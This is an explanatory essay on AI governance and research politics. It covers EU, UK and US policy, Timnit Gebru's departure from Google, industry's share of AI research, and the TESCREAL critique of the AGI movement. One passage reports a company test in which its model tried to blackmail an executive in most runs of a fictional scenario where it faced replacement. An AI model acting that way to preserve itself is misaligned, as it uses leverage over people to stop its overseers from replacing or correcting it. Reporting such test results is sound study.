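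The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is mostly about present harms. It bans social scoring, the mass scraping of face pictures from the internet and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. It sets strict rules for systems that affect hiring, credit, benefits, policing and migration. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and adds further rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. The preamble lists both loss of control and harmful bias among these risks.

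The critics' best evidence comes from the code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission, covering makers of general-purpose AI models. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies have to consider threats to fundamental rights only when they look for further risks. Civil liberties groups objected. Defenders can reply that discrimination usually arises when someone applies a model to a decision, and that the rules on hiring or benefits apply there. But those rules were not due to take effect until August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, saying the technical standards weren't ready.

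Britain's AI Safety Institute, the successor to the taskforce, originally counted effects on society, including bias, as part of its work. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias lost its place, but child abuse images are also a present harm, and the change had more to do with the politics of that winter than with extinction. Days earlier, Britain had refused to sign an international declaration on inclusive AI. In the United States, the government removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers, Wired reported, so it was not choosing between the two fields.

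President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and told agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office.

American states have legislated far more on present harms than on catastrophe. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted in 38 states in 2025, and only a few deal with catastrophe. The best known of those few are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

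The laws that states dropped or weakened are harder to reconcile with the claim that there is no trade-off. Within two weeks of signing SB 53, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss staff. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems, but its legislature delayed the law in August 2025, before it took effect. Texas now prohibits AI built with the intent to discriminate, but under its law a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove intent.

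Extinction talk is a poor explanation for these decisions. A rule about hiring software burdens thousands of employers, who lobby against it, while SB 53 burdens a handful of companies. Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots that month, after reports of teenagers' suicides. The timing doesn't fit either. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* noted that since the alarm of 2023 people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Trump's revocation, the British change and Colorado's delay all came during that lull. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, efforts to address those harms should have fared better once it subsided.

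### Who gets a hearing

The critics' better argument is that extinction talk changes whom governments listen to, and they can make it even if they give up all four predictions in their simple form. If the danger is a future superintelligence, the experts are the people building it, whereas people who have been wrongfully arrested are among the experts on that harm. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that are already documented.

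At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, for example, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and job losses. That was a reasonable way to divide the work only if those bodies were actually working on those problems.

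Donors have also paid for access to policymakers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The money went through a new organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million to start. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards remote dangers and rules that would suit the leading companies. Horizon said that it did not direct its fellows' work. The arrangement is not unusual, since scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and Politico did not link the fellows' access to any particular law. A critic can still fairly ask whether anyone funds similar placements for people such as former data workers.

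Congress spent relatively little time on catastrophic risk. Only one of the nine private forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023 was about doomsday scenarios, and it shared a day with the forum on national security. Others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright. Deborah Raji, whose audits the critics cite, attended the first forum, as did Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. In their May 2024 plan, the senators called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, and Congress passed no general law on either present harms or catastrophic risk. The companies benefited from this outcome, and talk of extinction did not cause it.

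Industry was already prominent in press coverage of AI by 2018. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a study of the British press from that year, in which nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Time reported that when Altman was publicly calling for regulation in 2023, OpenAI had been lobbying European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. That classification would have brought strict duties over present harms.

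Talk of extinction adds urgency to insiders' warnings. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. By the afternoon after he resigned, according to Axios, Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing, and even Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of racing China, wanted guardrails. It is hard to think of a case in which Congress responded within a day to a wrongly arrested person or a Kenyan data worker.

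Yet some of the critics gained from the same alarm. The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, lists four press appearances from 29 June to 26 August 2026 and 14 from 13 September to 13 November. The institute compiles the list itself, and an election in the second period may explain some of the increase. But Amba Kak, its co-director, told the Guardian a week after Coxon's resignation that the news about AI safety had opened a "policy window", and in October her colleague Kate Brennan used a New York Times round table on rules for AI companies to talk about harm to people now.

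## Who decides what AI research gets done?

Politicians who want advice on AI have to ask people who know how it works, and many of those people work for AI companies or receive funding from them. The critics warn that this can lead to industry capture, in which companies shape the research or regulation meant to scrutinize them. The case they cite most often is Gebru's departure from Google, a good deal of which is on record because journalists obtained emails from both sides.

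### Gebru's last weeks at Google

Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the draft of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in October 2020, and that he replied he would learn from reading it. According to Vice, the authors submitted it for internal review on 7 October and Google approved it a day later. They then sent it to a conference.

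About six weeks later Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, called Gebru to a video meeting at two or three hours' notice. She ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper, or else remove her name and those of several colleagues, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia had given Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing objections to the paper, and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. By Gebru's account, the document criticised the paper for handling topics "casually" and painting too bleak a picture, and claimed that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the dangers described. Gebru sent back a six-page response asking how she might revise the paper. The following Monday Kacholia wrote to ask whether Gebru and her co-authors would comply.

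On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she'd had time to make sure her team could cope. The second went to an internal mailing list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge was accountable for the results, and suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

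Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day. She wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" and that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru, who was on holiday, had already lost access to her work account.

### Did she resign, or did Google fire her?

Gebru has always said that Google fired her. Dean wrote in an email to staff that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that "we accept and respect her decision to resign". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints his email and her message to the mailing list, but not the email in which she set out those demands. Outsiders have to rely on the two sides' paraphrases of it, which largely agree. She said that she would leave if Google refused, on a date still to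 be settled. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes her as having asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday.

Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, so Google didn't invent the resignation. But Google chose the date on its own, made it immediate and also gave a disciplinary reason, which an employer doesn't need when someone is leaving by choice. "Fired" is therefore the better word for what happened on 2 December.

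Other points remain in dispute. Dean wrote that the paper was shared with Google only a day before the conference deadline, instead of the two weeks Google requires. Google approved it anyway, and Vice reported that employees who examined the company's records found that 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline. Dean also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. The draft cited 128 works, and the conference accepted it.

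Dean had a point about energy. At a staff meeting in February 2021, he complained that Gebru and her co-authors had cited a figure "off by close to a factor of a hundred", and a correction Google published in April put the error at a factor of 88 for its own equipment. Google had run the original search and could have sent them the right number in October. A wrong figure is an ordinary reason to ask for a revision, and Gebru had asked for guidance on revising.

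Nobody outside Google knows who decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. One employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it got to search and advertising, and language models had recently become part of Google's search engine. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams, which had closer ties to Google's products. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their comments around the company. Some colleagues found her hard to work with, and one described her behaviour as "very far outside the norm".

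Google's executives could order researchers to withdraw a finished and approved paper about a technology the company sells, without telling them who objected. This is on record. It is enough to support the charge of corporate capture, and it would be just as worrying if Gebru had clearly resigned.

### The protests, and what Google changed

Within two days more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. Dastin and Dave (2021) report in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* that nearly 2,700 employees eventually signed. In mid-December the company's AI researchers sent management a list of demands. They said they had "lost trust" in Kacholia and wanted her out of their chain of command (Fortune, 2020), and they asked for an apology and Gebru's reinstatement. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to staff that Google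 had to accept responsibility for a prominent Black leader having "left Google unhappily", a phrase that avoided the question of who had ended her employment. Gebru was unimpressed and objected to talk of "de-escalation strategies", according to ITPro's *Google CEO's apology for Timnit Gebru firing misses the mark*.

Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, wrote a program to search her work email for notes on discrimination. In January Google locked her account and suspended her, and on 19 February 2021 it fired her for breaking its code of conduct and security rules. According to VentureBeat, the company said she had removed confidential documents and "private data of other employees". Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. She doesn't seem to have denied moving files, and many employers would dismiss someone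 for that. But she had also told reporters in December that Google's treatment of research was becoming "a serious problem of censorship", so it isn't surprising that colleagues suspected retaliation.

On the day it fired Mitchell, Google announced the end of its inquiry into Gebru's departure but did not publish the findings. Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity". According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), Google would tie vice-presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, streamline the publishing of research, hire more people to work on keeping staff, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Google also put Marian Croak, a respected engineer who had not worked on AI ethics, in charge of ten teams, and had researchers try out a questionnaire meant to spare most papers any extra review. But a source at Google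 told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would in future need more input from lawyers and product teams. KTVZ reported Gebru's reply to the changes, which was that Google had fired her for asking for things and now thought it should probably do some of them, "without holding anyone accountable".

In February 2025, after President Trump had turned the federal government against diversity programmes, Google dropped its targets for hiring people from under-represented groups.

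### How much of the field belongs to companies

One company's treatment of two researchers would matter less if most AI research happened outside industry. *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, published in Science in 2023 by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, measures industry's role in what research needs (people, computers and data) and in what it produces. The table combines some of the paper's results with a later count of supercomputers.

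| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates taking their first job | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences (at least one company author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Computing power in known AI supercomputers | 40% (2019) | 80% (2025) |

In 2021 the average company model was 29 times the size of the average university model. Ahmed and colleagues also report that American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI that year, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The company figure covers a great deal besides research, including products and marketing, so the gap in research money is smaller, though still very large.

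These figures are out of date, and the imbalance has grown since. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2025, up from nearly 90 per cent in 2024 and about 60 per cent in 2023. A model counts as notable if it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations, had historical importance or came into wide use. The supercomputer figures come from Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compiled a list of some 500 machines in 2025. They estimate that the list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, because owners tend not to disclose their machines, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

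These numbers show who can build and run the AI systems that the public uses, and therefore whose permission a researcher may need to study them. They don't measure who chooses the research questions. According to the 2025 edition of the index, universities still wrote more of the hundred most-cited AI papers in each recent year than companies did. A student with one graphics card can also choose her own questions, within limits.

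That position might lead to control over research in four ways: through employing researchers, giving them grants, letting them use computers and models, and approving their papers. The evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

### Jobs

The job market influences what researchers learn before they have written anything. A doctoral student who hopes to join an AI company has good reason to learn the methods that companies use. Students of AI ethics have the same incentive and fewer alternatives. Simonite found in 2021 that AI ethics jobs outside the big companies were scarcer and much worse paid, especially for people without a computer science doctorate, because AI ethics falls between university departments.

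The critics' evidence about what AI research prioritizes comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues. They took 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and recorded, sentence by sentence, what each paper's authors presented as good about their work. They found 59 values. Performance, meaning better scores than earlier methods, appeared in 96 papers, and generalization, efficiency and novelty were also common. Only 15 papers explained how the project met a need in society, and one discussed possible harm. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24 to 55 per cent between the two periods.

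The study can't establish that companies caused the neglect of social needs. Computer scientists were already competing over test scores in the 1980s, when the American military ran contests in speech recognition. A paper about a faster training algorithm may also have no particular harm to discuss. And the sample ends in 2019, a year before one of the two conferences began asking authors for a statement about the wider impact of their work.

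*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, provides a better test by comparing companies' research with universities'. Company researchers covered a smaller range of topics than academics and had more influence. They specialised in deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing, at the expense of other methods, applications such as health, and work on AI's social and ethical implications. This is the most direct evidence that industry's agenda differs from that of academics, but it doesn't show whose agenda is better. Deep learning produced the systems that proved theorems in 2026, so companies' focus on it looks like good technical judgement. But technical success doesn't make AI's social consequences less important, so it doesn't excuse companies for neglecting them.

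### Grants

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies to cigarette makers in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). From the 1950s, tobacco firms funded university research on the causes of cancer. The money made the firms look responsible, let them influence what universities and individual scientists worked on, and helped them find academics who might speak up for them. The Abdallas think that technology companies' funding has similar effects, though they don't claim that anyone intends this.

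Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Wired described an early version of the study in October 2020. The Abdallas could identify the research funders for 83 of 135 professors, and 48 of the 83, or 58 per cent, had received money from one of 14 technology companies. Of 33 professors who worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie to the industry when the Abdallas also counted internships, sabbaticals and second jobs. The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because this broad definition counts a professor who spent a summer at Microsoft as a student the same as one whose laboratory runs on Google's money. The four computer science departments are also among the richest in North America, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

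Some of the money goes to whole communities of researchers. In 2016 Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors of the workshop that grew into the main conference on fairness in AI, now called FAccT. By 2019 DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter had joined them as sponsors of the conference, which Gebru helped to organise. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft argue that fairness researchers should treat corporate ties as a conflict of interest. They draw on medicine and public health, where companies have caused scandals for decades by paying for the evaluation of their own products.

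The conference's organisers did act once, removing Google as a sponsor after Gebru's dismissal. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. He had applied in December 2020, when he still regarded Gebru and Mitchell's team as a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do. These decisions are evidence that funding had not bought everyone's loyalty, although a tenured professor can refuse $60,000 more easily than a doctoral student.

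There is evidence from medicine that funding affects results. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results on how well a treatment worked. The difference persisted when the reviewers allowed for obvious design flaws, so it probably arose in subtler ways, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor. Nobody has done an equivalent study of AI ethics, where researchers rarely run enough similar trials to compare.

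Money can also change a field without changing any scientist's mind, as Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed with a mathematical model in 2017. In their model, a company funds researchers whose honest methods already suit it, and their laboratories then publish more and attract more students. As a simple illustration, suppose that 100 researchers divide equally between two questions. Company money lets each of the 50 working on the first question train two successors, while each of the others trains one. After three generations, 400 people work on the first question and 50 on the second. The share working on the first has risen from half to 89 per cent, although all 400 chose the question freely and can honestly say that funding did not influence their conclusions.

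The same reasoning applies to every funder, including the donors who pay for AI safety research and the foundations that support the critics. Companies differ mainly because they sell what the researchers study.

### Access to computers and models

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Whittaker argues that the advances in AI since 2012 came less from new ideas than from quantities of data and computing power that only a few companies had. Academics who want to work on the leading methods must therefore rent or borrow these companies' machines, or take a second job at one of the companies. She compares this with the Cold War, when the American military paid for so much science that it decided which fields would flourish.

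The cost of the experiments supports her argument. The AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million. The US National Science Foundation gives each of its national AI institutes about $20 million over five years, so by that estimate, training one model cost nearly as much as funding four institutes for five years.

But much of the research that the critics want costs very little. "Gender Shades" needed only public portraits and programs that anyone could pay to use. Such work depends on whether companies let outsiders examine their products, and under what conditions. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its programming model, three days' notice that it was shutting the model down. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex and that nobody would be able to reproduce their results. After complaints,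 OpenAI kept it available to researchers. A year later, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue independent researchers who test their systems in good faith, because the usual terms of service forbid much of what such tests involve.

Companies also tell outsiders less than they used to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Stanford and several other universities, scores developers on what they disclose about things like training data, labour and computing. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Outsiders can still measure what a chatbot says about Black defendants, but they can't find out which part of its training made it say that.

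### Review before publication

The best evidence of interference concerns publication, because drafts can be compared with the published papers. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) came out three weeks after Gebru's departure. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Staff said that in June 2020 it also began telling researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects. These included bias in Google's services, face analysis, the oil industry, China, Israel, religion and content recommendation systems. Reuters could not establish whether the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had gone through this process.

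A manager reviewing a study of recommendation systems like YouTube's told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft expressed concern that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and "insufficient diversity of content". The published version said instead that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It also omitted YouTube's name and any credit to Google's researchers.

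Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, and his colleagues showed in a December 2020 paper that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. In an email to hundreds of colleagues, which Dastin and Dave saw, Carlini wrote that lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the researchers to delete references to Google's technology and the finding about copyright. Google replied that it had no objection to the topic, and that the lawyers had corrected legal terms that the researchers used inaccurately.

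The company's answer may be partly true, since computer scientists do misuse legal words and "breach" has a precise meaning in data protection law, but it doesn't explain why a lawyer would need to replace "dangers". The copyright finding also turned out to matter. Authors and publishers have been suing AI companies over the same problem since 2023, and an admission of it in a 2020 Google paper would have been useful to them.

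Carlini's paper involved more than a hundred emails between its authors and the reviewers, but its main finding still came out, and "Stochastic Parrots" cited it. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and Reuters documented interference in three papers. The known cases are a poor measure of interference, though, because the rule asked researchers to consult before starting on a subject. A researcher who hears that a topic means months of meetings with lawyers may choose another one, leaving no draft to leak.

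Later reports suggest that commercial secrecy has become a bigger obstacle than sensitivity to criticism. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. In 2017 Google had published the design on which nearly all of today's language models depend, and its competitors soon used it. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and working as the company's advocate. OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. The OpenAI case is closer to what the critics fear than the DeepMind embargo is, because OpenAI's economists study the effect of AI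 on jobs, where an unwelcome result would matter to legislators.

### Do companies suppress bad news?

Companies do publish research that embarrasses them. In 2021 Twitter released a study by its own staff which found that its algorithm amplified politicians on the right more than those on the left in six of the seven countries examined. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 per cent of runs of a fictional scenario in which it faced replacement. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini showed that Microsoft's program made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. She had given her bosses little warning. A product manager asked her some questions, and then her laboratory put the New York Times article about the study on its homepage.

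The Google team also had influence that an outside critic would have lacked. One member spoke privately with an engineer about Gmail's suggested replies, which assumed that engineers were men, and Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. The team helped persuade the company to sell face recognition only for identifying public figures, and only to media customers it had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling theirs for almost any purpose. Both changes benefited users, and outside audits might have taken years to achieve them.

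Company researchers can criticise their employers, but only for as long as the employers allow it. No law or contract protected the researchers at Microsoft, Google or Twitter. Microsoft's laboratory had a tradition of keeping its distance from the business. Google's laboratory was less separate, and Google stopped allowing the criticism within a day. Twitter's ethics team, which had publicised the study of political bias, was eliminated in the layoffs after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

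Whether a company publishes bad news about AI also seems to depend on the subject. Anthropic's blackmail test fits its public position that AI is powerful and needs careful developers, and the critics regard such results as advertising. That is unfair to the research, which other laboratories can check, but it is reasonable to ask which findings a company has no interest in publishing. Google's lawyers removed a finding that could have led to lawsuits. Leading developers rarely, if ever, publish studies of what their contractors pay data workers. Research on those subjects needs funding from elsewhere.

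### Could the public afford its own?

Another reply is that modern AI is expensive, and expensive science always ends up in few hands. Nobody complains that most physicists can't afford a particle accelerator. High cost explains why few organisations can train the largest models, but not why they have to be companies. About two dozen governments pay for CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and scientists from universities around the world decide together what its machines will look for.

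Governments have started to buy computers for researchers. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot programme that the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives academics free computing time and access to models. Companies supply much of this, with Nvidia pledging $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, mostly in the form of their own services. Whittaker had predicted that such schemes would strengthen the firms that rent out the machines, though researchers who would otherwise have had nothing may reasonably not care. In Britain, Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. By then xAI had about 200,000 chips in Memphis.

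Open-weight models have done more to widen access. The developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable equipment can run, inspect and change it. Hugging Face's small reproduction of Anthropic's work on Claude, for example, used an open model. Researchers don't need permission for such studies, and they can keep using a model they have downloaded even if the company withdraws it, as OpenAI nearly did with Codex. But the developer still chooses the training data, including its languages, and usually doesn't publish it, so most of the complaints about documentation in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper apply to open-weight models too.

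A few groups outside the industry have built language models in the way the critics recommend. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The model was as large as GPT-3 and covered 46 natural languages, and the volunteers documented the sources of its training text. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code. These models have never matched the best commercial systems of their time, and researchers can't learn from BLOOM how a commercial chatbot that a hospital has bought will behave.

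### What a financial tie proves

Industry's defenders are right that financial ties prove nothing about a particular paper. Readers who dismissed Google's correction of the energy figure because Google wrote it would have gone on believing a number that was far too high. Gebru's arguments should also be judged on their merits, even though her institute depends on foundations that care about inequality. In both cases, the financial tie is a reason to check the work. Anyone could check the energy figure, because Patterson and colleagues published the numbers behind their calculation.

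Checking can catch a wrong answer, but it can't reveal the studies that nobody began. The evidence for capture is strongest on access to commercial systems and on publication, where it includes closed accounts, confidential reviews and edited drafts. It is weaker on grants, where researchers have counted ties but not measured their effects. On jobs, it is well established that companies and universities research different topics, but the reasons are open to argument.

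In April 2021, some founding editors of a journal of AI ethics proposed that company researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how, and that companies set up channels for whistle-blowers. Five months earlier, Gebru had asked Google for much the same information about the vetting of her own paper. Disclosure would require very little of companies, and readers would at least know which papers a lawyer had reviewed. Medical journals already require authors to declare what part the sponsor played in a study, including in the decision to publish it. But disclosure would not give outsiders more computing power, or help researchers who drop a subject before writing anything.

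## What is the TESCREAL argument, and does it succeed?

Control over money and computers helps explain how companies steer research, but not why so many founders of AI companies set out to build AGI. Gebru and Torres offer an explanation in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that AGI is a poor goal for engineers because nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is meant to do everything. They attribute the field's pursuit of AGI to a history that leads back to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

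Readers can accept either argument without the other, because the inventors' beliefs, however ugly, don't determine whether a system is safe or can be tested. The historical argument has drawn most of the publicity and anger.

### Seven ideologies

In a 2023 conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the acronym began as a way to save space. Whenever their draft mentioned Nick Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, a former Extropian and a founder of longtermism, with close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. Other people needed similar introductions. The definitions below are condensed from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a web guide to the paper.

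| Ideology | Central idea | Leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, driven by technology and free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon surpass people and change history abruptly | Ray Kurzweil |
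| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and conscious machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should use this skill to make AI turn out well | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority | Toby Ord |

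Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. The bundle's members split into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and doomers, who think it probably will. According to Torres, both groups hope for the same future of immortality, digital minds and space colonies.

### The evidence for the history

Gebru and Torres base their argument partly on the overlapping membership of the TESCREAL movements. Yudkowsky was an active Extropian in the 1990s, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and started the rationalist blog LessWrong in 2009. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, with the stated aim of building "transhuman AGI", and later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to him, co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

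The same funders also appear repeatedly. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million and invested in DeepMind after its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached him around the institute's 2010 conference. Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backed DeepMind too. In 2015 Musk, Thiel and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud. Not every claimed link is as well supported. Globaia shows $5.16 million going from Open Philanthropy to Musk's company xAI, but the recipient was the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

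Gebru and Torres use texts to support the link to eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. California forcibly sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. In 1996 leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages on that list, and apologised for it in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people may have more children than intelligent ones. Globaia cites a former effective altruist, Carla Cremer, who reported that the movement's main organisation had tested a way of scoring people that took points away from anyone with an average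 IQ.

Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected a roundabout connection and was surprised to find a direct one.

### What does the origin prove?

The evidence does show that this network helped start the AGI companies. Sam Altman, who had no reason to help Gebru and Torres, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to found OpenAI.

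But the ambition is older than the network. McCarthy's 1955 Dartmouth proposal, written two years before Huxley's essay, already aimed at machines that could do the most advanced kinds of human thinking. The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who was warning about new weapons. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the complaint about the other strands. Gebru has a better reply, that eugenic undertones run through AI research in general, but that would make the seven ideologies less distinctive.

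Even an unbroken line of descent wouldn't show that the present idea is wrong. Judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it is the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed the idea of correlation, and his fellow eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of modern statistics, which researchers now use to find racial bias in software. Tracing origins this way can also be used against any view, including the critics' own. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, traces their language about secular religion to twentieth-century theological disputes. That origin no more refutes Gebru and Torres than Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society refutes transhumanism.

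Historians can still use a movement's origins to decide what to look for. These movements could plausibly have inherited an obsession with ranking minds on a single scale from eugenics, and the mailing list and the scoring scheme are evidence that some people in them had it. The passage on dysgenic pressures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bostrom went on to say that measured IQ had been rising and that human evolution was too slow for the problem to matter.

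Transhumanists also say they leave enhancement to individual choice, whereas the old eugenicists used the power of the state. Torres answers that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. That is a reasonable worry about clinics that help parents select embryos, since parents who decline might feel they had failed their children. It applies much less to language models, because training one doesn't determine who gets born.

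The last step of the argument is the hardest to defend. According to the abstract reproduced by DAIR, eugenic attitudes in the movement to build AGI result in "systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power". Yet nobody has shown that a plan for AGI contributed to the face analysis programs that failed on darker-skinned women, and Robodebt ran on simple arithmetic. Unrepresentative data and cost-cutting explain most of the harms that the critics have documented. Gebru does suggest how the ideology could make things worse. She told Truthdig that it suits billionaires because, under it, saving humanity matters more than, for example, racial discrimination in a Tesla factory. Someone could use it as an excuse in that way, but factory owners already had other excuses before longtermism existed.

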